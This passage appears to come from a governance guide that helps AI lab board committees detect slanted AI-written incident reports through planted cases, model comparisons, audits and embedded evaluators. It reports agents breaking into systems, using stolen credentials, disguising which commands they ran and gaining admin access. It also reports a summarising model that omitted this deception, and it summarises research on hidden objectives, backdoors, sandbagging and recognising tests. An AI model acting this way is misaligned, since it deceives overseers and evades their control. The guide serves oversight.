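Security staff might stop real work to respond to a planted incident, so a person outside the reporting team should be able to confirm quickly that it is planted. The adviser should then replace it with a spare. The adviser also has to remove planted incidents from the final figures. If a draft board paper counted 206 incidents and 26 were planted, the correct figure would be 180, and management should not send 206 to a regulator.

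### Comparing unrelated models

In the third test, the report-writing model and two models from unconnected makers read the same records and list every session that meets the written definition of an incident. A person then reads the sessions on which they disagree. This test doesn't require planted cases or a guess about whom a slant might favour.

Suppose the three models read the 480 sessions that the monitor flagged, and agree on whether to include 430 of them. At 15 minutes each, a reviewer could read the other 50 in about 12 hours, instead of the 120 needed for all 480. If the lab's model alone left out 30 of those 50, and each of the other two models alone left out ten, the reviewer should ask what the 30 have in common. They might all be in a format that the lab's model handles badly, or all concern one product. The reviewer should also sample the 430, because all three models can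 make the same mistake.

*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) found that comparing models works much better when testers know where to look. One team trained pairs of nearly identical models, one of which had a hidden behaviour, and another team had to find it. In one round, a small language model promoted Tide, a detergent brand, when users asked about laundry. A general benchmark pointed the testers towards geography, which was unrelated, and most of their attempts to examine the model's internals failed. The behaviour appeared when they gave the model prompts on relevant subjects. A board has an advantage because it knows that the outputs to test are board papers.

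In another round, the testers extracted a hidden system prompt in full by getting the model to write in a supposedly private scratchpad. A committee's adviser could try the same method to check whether the logged system prompt is the one the model is using.

### What researchers found when they searched for hidden objectives

Blind exercises, in which testers search for a behaviour that other researchers have planted, show how well such searches work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring used in its training and to hide that it was doing so. Of the four teams that tried to find the objective, the three that could examine the weights and search the training data succeeded. The fourth team could only question the model and failed, but because it was the only team with such limited access, its failure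 could have been due to bad luck or less skill.

Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI agents. Its paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent with tools for questioning the model, searching its training data and examining its internals solved the puzzle in 13 per cent of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. The data search and the tools for examining internals were key to success, which supports the idea that access mattered in the original exercise. Anthropic had developed the agent on this puzzle, so it may do worse on a new one.

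*AuditBench*, a 2026 benchmark, covers far more cases. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. Anthropic reports that the stronger version of this training cut confessions to under 2 per cent, so asking a model whether it is biased is close to useless. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts by questioning alone and 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which had another model write many opening passages for the investigated model to continue. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent.

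Two of the planted behaviours resemble slant in a board report. Some models summarised information in ways that promoted themselves, and the agent reliably detected this because it showed in ordinary answers. Others gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this behaviour by questioning, and none of the tools for examining the models' internals helped. It did better with a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then checked how the model treated such users. This succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. A report-writing model that favoured only the chief executive's office would be equally hard to catch from any other account, so the adviser should test it through the accounts and templates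 that staff use for real board papers.

The *AuditBench* results may understate what a good auditor could do now, because the investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. They may also overstate it, since Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise in other ways.

Secret loyalties have been harder to find. Lamerton and Roger tried five ways of questioning their models, including asking directly and writing the start of an answer for the model to finish. Testers who did not know which politician the loyalty favoured never exposed it, even if they knew what triggered it. Testers who knew the politician succeeded between zero and 17 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the method. Yet when the trigger was present, the models acted on the loyalty about 70 per cent of the time.

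Checking the training data worked better. The researchers had another model rate 100 random training conversations from each dataset for anything worrying. When one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven that got the worst rating were planted. When about one in 32 was planted, one of the three that got the worst rating was. These counts are small, but one suspicious example would be enough to start an inquiry. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a careful attacker could write training data that looks harmless.

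In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) say that standard evaluations can detect a consistent political bias fairly easily, unlike a behaviour that appears only when triggered. These evaluations do not include board papers, so a model could pass them and still favour leadership, but a paired or seeded test should catch a broad slant of that kind.

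Testers also wrongly flag harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse in a test than it can. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were harmless but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours on the models and judged only one correctly. It flagged all three harmless models and, according to an online summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging*, called one of the sandbagging models "the only model that should be deployed". After 80 more hours, with permission to train the models, the team judged two of the five correctly, fewer than it could expect from tossing a coin for each model.

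The opposing team had designed those models to fool the testers. In an Anthropic test, a human auditor helped by an AI agent correctly separated three models that sabotaged their work from two that did not, but the three had not been trained to hide it. A committee's chances of detecting slant therefore depend heavily on whether the alteration was clumsy or made by someone who expected a search.

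### What access to ask for

In the research so far, more access to a model has not always uncovered more. The successful human teams had weights and training data, but in *AuditBench* the tools that examined a model's internals did worse than the best ways of questioning it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (2026) found that access to internals helped somewhat in detecting lies, but apparently not with kinds of deception that differed from those the detector had been trained on. Other evidence favours access to internals. An entrant in a contest to find hidden triggers wrote in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* that prompting had failed, but that examining the models' internals had worked on some of them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also cites studies in which partial access to internals revealed behaviours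 that questioning had missed.

A committee should ask for the fine-tuning data first, because a director can read some of it and it clearly contributed to the successful searches. If 3 per cent of the training examples were planted, a random sample of 100 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, though the reader would still have to recognise it. If only one in 1,000 was planted, the chance would be below 10 per cent, so a model would have to screen the whole set.

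Access to the weights is also worth requesting, particularly if the outside tests find something that nobody can explain. Management may resist, but the adviser could use the weights on the lab's sealed machines without taking a copy. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside testers can often only send questions to a model, and even that is at the developer's discretion. A board committee, however, can write its adviser's access into its charter.

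### When a model recognises the test

Many models can tell when somebody is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of this ability, points out that a test loses its value if the model behaves differently in real use. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had guessed which benchmark it was facing during a web research test. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic's system card for the next version, Opus 4.7, says the model mentioned being tested in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts in one evaluation. Such figures are a lower limit, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it (*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, 2026).

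Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. In one Anthropic experiment, suppressing this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it more likely to misbehave in some staged scenarios. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing open-weight models' remarks about being tested had at most small effects on their answers. It also cites evidence that models may behave more safely because of what they learned about evaluations in training, without ever mentioning evaluations. These findings are compatible if unspoken recognition of a test affects behaviour more than remarks about it do.

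One outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's behaviour because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which mentions the case, calls such awareness "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". It also describes a possible remedy. Researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. The adviser would need the model's weights to adjust it this way.

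Of the three tests, seeded incidents are the hardest for the report-writing model to detect, because it does its ordinary quarterly job and nothing in its instructions is unusual. To make paired tests harder to detect, the adviser should use the real system prompt and a full set of records, changing one detail among hundreds. Tests on a separate copy of the model are much weaker evidence, because someone who deliberately altered the model could also train it to write honestly everywhere except in the live reporting system.

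### Rare subjects and later changes

A slant may appear only on subjects that seldom come up, such as an incident in which the chief executive personally overrode a safety team. Suppose such cases make up one in 50 of the incidents from which the adviser draws the 40 seeds. The chance that the seeds include even one is 55 per cent, and the model could omit it from its report without noticeably lowering the total. Anthropic's automated evaluations had the same difficulty, failing mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. The adviser should therefore ask directors which subjects would embarrass leadership most, write several cases about each, and report those results separately from the total.

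Somebody could also alter the model after it passes the test. The model file's fingerprint and the log of prompt changes should show whether the adviser tested the same model that wrote the board paper. The test date should also be secret, and some planted cases should arrive in the last weeks before the board meets. If an urgent update changes the model after that, the adviser should compare the old and new versions before directors rely on the report.

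### Reading the results

Suppose one lab in 100 had a reporting system that had fallen to 65 per cent (a made-up figure), and the committee at each of 10,000 labs ran the 40-case test. About 97 of the 100 bad systems would raise an alarm, but so would about 153 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 39 per cent of the alarms would be right. A result as low as 26 is much stronger evidence of a bad system than a result that only just reaches the alarm level, but the adviser should repeat the test with new cases either way.

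A second failure would establish that the system is losing incidents, but not that anyone intended it to. Directors should not rely on its count until somebody has explained the loss. A stricter flagging threshold, like the one in the earlier example, could explain the entire drop in the count. The adviser should trace each of the 14 missing cases through the system. If the monitor never flagged 12 of them and a reviewer dismissed the other two, the report-writing model did not cause the loss. If the monitor flagged all 14, the reviewers kept them and they disappeared during drafting, the adviser should examine the model, its prompt and the rejected drafts.

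A careless model usually omits incidents that embarrass the chief executive about as often as incidents that embarrass a rival. But errors can also lean one way without anyone intending it, as they did in the summaries of hotel reviews. The adviser should run the same records through the lab's public model with a plain prompt. If that model makes the same omissions, the cause is probably a weakness the models share, not an alteration to the report-writing model, although directors still need a corrected report.

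A pass is harder to interpret. If the report included 37 of the 40 planted cases, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 98 per cent. The result also applies only to the kinds of incident the adviser planted and the version of the model then in use. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit method that produces a claim limited in these ways instead of a score. The adviser might tell the board: "On 14 September the live system reported 37 of 40 planted incidents of six listed kinds. We planted none involving the chief executive."

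## Checking reports against other evidence, and acting on a mismatch

A reporting system can pass a test that uses planted incidents and still miss a kind of incident that nobody thought to plant. Directors therefore also need evidence that leadership's models did not produce, which can come from internal audit, people who read raw records, outside evaluators and reports to regulators. If this evidence contradicts a board paper, the committee has to act quickly, because the people who could explain the mismatch may also be able to remove the evidence of it.

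### Internal audit that answers to the board

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposed that AI labs set up internal audit teams, which are already common in finance. The chief risk officer tells directors how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how reliable that account is. In the hypothetical quarter used earlier, the head of monitoring would report 180 incidents, and the head of internal audit would report that a stricter threshold explained the fall from 320.

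Schuett found no public sign that any leading lab had such a team. He also suggested that internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers. An engineer who noticed an odd threshold change might find it easier to tell an auditor than to call a director. But Schuett thought it was hard to know whether internal audit would have changed anything in OpenAI's 2023 dispute.

Schuett warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that few people know both AI and auditing. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends isolating auditors from peer pressure so that they can challenge decisions. To provide some of that isolation, the committee should hire the head of internal audit and set his or her pay and budget. It should also have the auditors use the committee's model, because auditors increasingly use AI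 to read records, and at a lab they would probably pick the lab's own model.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways for labs to design internal audits. It distinguishes audits of the models, of the technical systems around them and of the company's governance. A system audit is the most useful for guarding against slanted reports, because it tests whether the logs capture the relevant activity and whether the monitors raise alerts that staff act on. A governance audit alone could falsely reassure directors. In 2017 the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, but its staff left known security flaws unpatched and attackers exploited them.

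Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. This keeps the most sensitive records inside the company, but the specialists may see less. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions, not on the underlying evidence. Engineers who move into internal audit should wait before auditing controls they helped design.

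Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year. If someone slanted a quarterly report just after the audit, the slant could affect four board papers before the next audit. Gomez and colleagues recommend more frequent audits after a serious incident, and rapid reviews that give limited assurance within six to eight weeks.

### How many raw records to read

In the hypothetical quarter, the monitor missed 220 real incidents among the 199,520 sessions that it did not flag. If an auditor read 300 of those sessions, picked at random, the chance of finding at least one incident would be:

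1 − (1 − 220/199,520)^300 ≈ 28%

The auditor would probably spend 75 hours reading 300 sessions, at 15 minutes each, and find nothing. That would be weak evidence that the monitor worked. If the monitor had missed 2,000 incidents, 11 times the number in the board paper, a sample of 300 sessions would still have about a 5 per cent chance of containing none of them.

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 220, the auditor would have to read about 2,700 sessions. That would take 675 hours, longer than the 580 hours staff spent reading every flagged session under the old threshold. It would also give only a rough estimate of the total, because the sample would contain about three incidents, and finding three would be consistent with anywhere from about 45 to 650 missed incidents.

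The auditor can do much better by starting with the sessions that scored just below the new threshold. The old threshold flagged 2,320 sessions, including 320 incidents, so the 1,840 sessions between the two thresholds contain 140 incidents, or about one in 13.

| Where the auditor reads | Sessions | Missed incidents | Sessions to read for a 95% chance of finding one | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
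| All unflagged sessions | 199,520 | 220 | 2,700 | 675 |
| Between the old and new thresholds | 1,840 | 140 | 38 | 10 |
| Below both thresholds | 197,680 | 80 | 7,300 | 1,800 |

Reading sessions that scored just below the threshold finds only incidents that the monitor nearly caught. To find those it scored as harmless, the auditor needs clues that don't depend on the monitor, such as the use of an administrator's password, a connection to an outside address or an alert from another security tool. Suppose 3,000 of the low-scoring sessions have one of these clues and contain 40 of the 80 incidents. The auditor would then need to read about 215 of them, which would take 54 hours.

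Targeted reading is therefore better when directors want to know whether the monitor is missing incidents and have some idea where to look, for example after a threshold change. It can't show how many incidents the monitor missed overall, because the auditor chooses sessions that are more likely to contain them. Random reading is better for estimating the total and for finding problems that nobody anticipated. With 100 hours, an auditor might read 300 targeted sessions and 100 random ones.

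These figures assume that readers recognise every incident they see. If they recognise four in five, they will need to read about a quarter more. Real sessions can also be far longer than the example's 50,000 tokens. A person reading at normal speed would need about 50 hours for a million-token transcript.

### What METR saw at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining transcripts from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. The paper is a good guide to what outsiders can get from a cooperative lab.

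OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The seven questions the two sides agreed on left out whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had been effective, and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

METR could request data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. On its first visit it worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. In its draft reports, METR pointed out the gaps in this evidence, and OpenAI invited it back twice. By the last visit OpenAI had added 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for sessions that mentioned the agents' main message board. METR also had about 1.2 million entries from that message board. It could not question the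 model behind about 95 per cent of the agents involved, because OpenAI had shut the model down and encrypted it.

To check how complete the transcripts were, METR picked 100 messages from the message board at random and tried to trace each to the session that produced it. It concluded that it had the transcripts of the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the message board's relevant activity, although many transcripts were missing small parts. A committee's adviser can run the same check on any two sets of records, preferably kept by different people. The companies that an agent attacks also have records. Hugging Face's account of when it cut the agents off matched METR's transcripts. Management would find it very hard to dismiss an incident that appeared in a victim's records but not in the board paper.

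Raw records can also mislead even if no one alters them afterwards. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. METR found only small trials of this technique but could not rule out subtler cases.

METR relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although that model accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved. One analysis missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the agents' point of view. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent label, the model's account did not make the deception clear. METR saw no evidence that this was deliberate, but could not rule it out. So an honest outside investigator can receive a slanted summary if the lab's own model reads the transcripts.

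METR's private report to OpenAI included more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. Directors should ask for the private report, along with earlier drafts and a list of what the company asked the evaluator to change.

### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a lab could check much more than a visiting team. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model misses risks from its use inside the company. Such testing also reveals little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where models run. Apollo hopes to do embedded evaluations itself, but its argument applies equally to the incident counts in board reports.

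On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says the company has started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

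OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI says they fulfill its commitments under the White House Accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. He hopes this first phase will lead to fuller access.

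Jacob Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about the whole lab, but checking a board report is a smaller task. Six people work about 3,100 hours in a quarter, so the 100 hours of reading in the example would take about 3 per cent of their time. The committee should ask for the evaluators' agreement to include one check of a board figure each quarter, and should meet the evaluators without management present.

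### Whether an evaluator the company chooses can be independent

Critics object that the labs choose the evaluators and set the terms. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide), the companies keep considerable control over what evaluators see, which risks they examine and what the public learns. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

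Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the Accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two labs could therefore keep the same promise with very different assessments. Desai is right about this gap, though she runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards.

Evaluators can feel pressure for reasons other than money. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. METR also says it knew a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but few evaluators would admit this so openly, and others may feel the same pressure.

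Evaluators also need employees to talk to them. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A committee that relies on evaluators should ask to see the rules on what employees may tell evaluators.

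Defenders of the arrangement can reply that these evaluators would have seen far less without the labs' consent, and that investors find financial audits useful even though companies pay for them. They can also point out that OpenAI gave METR more data when METR complained about gaps, and that Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

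At companies listed in the United States, the law makes the audit committee, not management, responsible for appointing and paying the financial auditor. A committee of an AI lab's board can likewise appoint and pay an evaluator. This would make the evaluator much more independent of the lab's leadership, which is what directors need. The public needs an evaluator that is independent of the company, and this would not provide one.

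Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings barely influence decisions about AI development. A committee can help by writing into its charter that it will discuss every finding and record its response.

### Regulators' filings and audit laws

Directors can also check board reports against the lab's filings with regulators, since a company can face penalties for false filings. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. If a lab had filed two such reports in a quarter and its board paper mentioned neither, directors could ask why. An incident that appeared only in the board paper would be weaker evidence of a problem, because the legal definition of a critical incident is much narrower than a lab's own. Agreement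 between the two would prove little if the same staff and models wrote both.

Laws and codes can also require a company to have its controls checked. Gomez and colleagues explain that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage the most serious risks and to report the results to the board. The companies can choose whether an internal team or an outside firm does the assessment. Schuett argues that regulation will eventually have to require such checks, since developers should not "grade their own homework".

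A director whose lab falls under Illinois's audit law should ask the committee's lawyers who appoints the auditor, which records the auditor can demand and whether the board receives the full report. A legally required audit would be less useful to directors if the chief executive chose the auditor and edited the findings.

### What to do when the figures do not match

If the adviser reads 38 sessions from just below the threshold and finds three incidents that the board paper left out, the committee should follow a sequence of steps it agreed on before anyone was under suspicion.

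| Step | Who acts | When |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the records | The committee's lawyers and adviser | The same day, before anyone asks management about the gap |
| Freeze changes to the reporting system | The committee's chair, in writing | The same day |
| Ask for an explanation | The managers responsible for the figure | Within five working days |
| Appoint outside counsel and technical staff | The committee | If the explanation fails or does not match the log |
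| Decide | The board, without anyone under investigation | After a first finding of fact, then again after the full inquiry |

The lawyers should tell everyone who holds relevant material to stop deleting it. Relevant material includes monitoring thresholds, every version of the models involved, rejected drafts and staff messages. The adviser should leave copies of the most important items with the outside trustee.

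Sensible repairs can destroy evidence. On 6 July, while dealing with an earlier security problem, OpenAI switched to a new copy of the software that its agents had been misusing. OpenAI says the switch erased every message the agents had left there. The records METR later used came from a copy that OpenAI made on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access that would have made it fairly easy to edit or delete messages. METR thinks significant changes were unlikely but could not rule them out.

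A freeze on changes should cover only the models, prompts, thresholds and data feeds behind board reports, so that research can continue. It must not leave the lab relying on a monitor that misses incidents, so staff can run a second copy at the old threshold and leave the existing one unchanged. The committee should also make sure that investigators can question a preserved model under supervision, which METR could not do.

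**Asking for an explanation.** The adviser should ask the head of monitoring and the chief of staff separately how they arrived at 180, before showing either of them the three sessions. This will often end the inquiry. If the head of monitoring says there were too many false alarms, and the same reason was logged on 12 August, the committee can restate the figure and require notice of future changes. Asking first also gives managers a chance to respond, which OpenAI's old board did not give Altman, according to the WilmerHale review.

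**Appointing outsiders.** The committee should choose lawyers who have not worked for the chief executive or depended on the company for business. The lawyers should tell employees at the start of each interview that they represent the committee, not the employee. The outside technical staff should be able to rebuild the board figure from raw records without help from the team that produced it.

The committee should set the dates and questions itself, and extend them if the evidence points beyond the original questions. According to The Decoder, METR says that a full investigation of an AI incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The committee could similarly allow two weeks to find the correct figure and longer to find out why the reported one was wrong.

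The board should postpone any decision that relied on the disputed figure, such as releasing a model, until it has the correct one. Everyone who received the wrong number, including regulators, should get a correction. The board might then move control of the threshold to another team, discipline someone or dismiss the chief executive. The minutes should record the board's reasons, because a court or a successor board may ask for them.

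### Telling an error from a deliberate slant

| Evidence | Suggests an error | Suggests intent |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Some mistakes make leadership look worse | Only bad news disappears |
| Timing | The change came with a routine update | The change followed a draft that leadership disliked |
| What managers used | They relied on the same wrong figure | They had the correct figure and used it themselves |
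| Records | The log is complete and gives a reason | Someone worked outside the log or deleted messages |
| Response | Staff look for similar mistakes | The explanation changes as new evidence appears |

The figures that managers used are usually the best evidence. If the safety team's internal dashboard showed 320 incidents when the board paper listed 180, somebody knew the higher number, and investigators can find out who saw both. A changing explanation is weaker evidence, because frightened employees also misremember and contradict themselves. A pattern in which only bad news disappears is also weaker evidence, because an unaltered model can produce the same pattern.

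Investigators should not infer a person's intent from a model's wording. METR's trouble with the account of the stolen credentials shows that a model can leave out the most important fact without any sign that somebody told it to. Evidence of intent has to come from what people did and said, including their messages, approvals, prompt edits and conversations with colleagues.

The board doesn't always need to prove intent before it acts. It can replace a head of monitoring who repeatedly sent wrong figures, or take the reporting system away from the chief executive's office after it fails. It should have much stronger evidence before accusing someone of deception, because a mistaken accusation would be unfair to that person and would make other managers less willing to report problems.

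### When leadership runs the systems or controls the vote

The people under investigation may administer the systems that hold the evidence. METR had to accept OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July. A board committee can go further and ask the board to give temporary control of the reporting systems to someone outside the investigated managers' chain of command, such as an engineer on loan to internal audit. Removing every administrator at once could stop the lab's work or weaken its security, so the board's order should cover only the reporting systems and the logs.

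If the chief executive refuses, the committee can still use evidence held elsewhere. The trustee has the fingerprints of the log, the cloud provider has its bills, and any company the agents attacked has its own records. This evidence may not show who altered a report, but it can show that the report was wrong.

If a founder has enough votes to replace the directors, a committee might prove that leadership deceived it and still be unable to remove anyone. The committee could take the evidence to a regulator or, at Anthropic, to the trustees who elect a majority of the board. Directors could also sue, though a case might take longer than their remaining time on the board.

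Resigning can make the dispute public. When a director of a company listed in the United States resigns because of a disagreement over its operations, policies or practices, the company must disclose this and file any letter in which the director explains the circumstances. A director of Meta or Anthropic could use such a letter to make the mismatch public, after taking legal advice about confidential information. A private company has no such duty. A director who resigns loses the right to inspect the company's records, so they should first make sure that the committee's lawyers have copies of the evidence.
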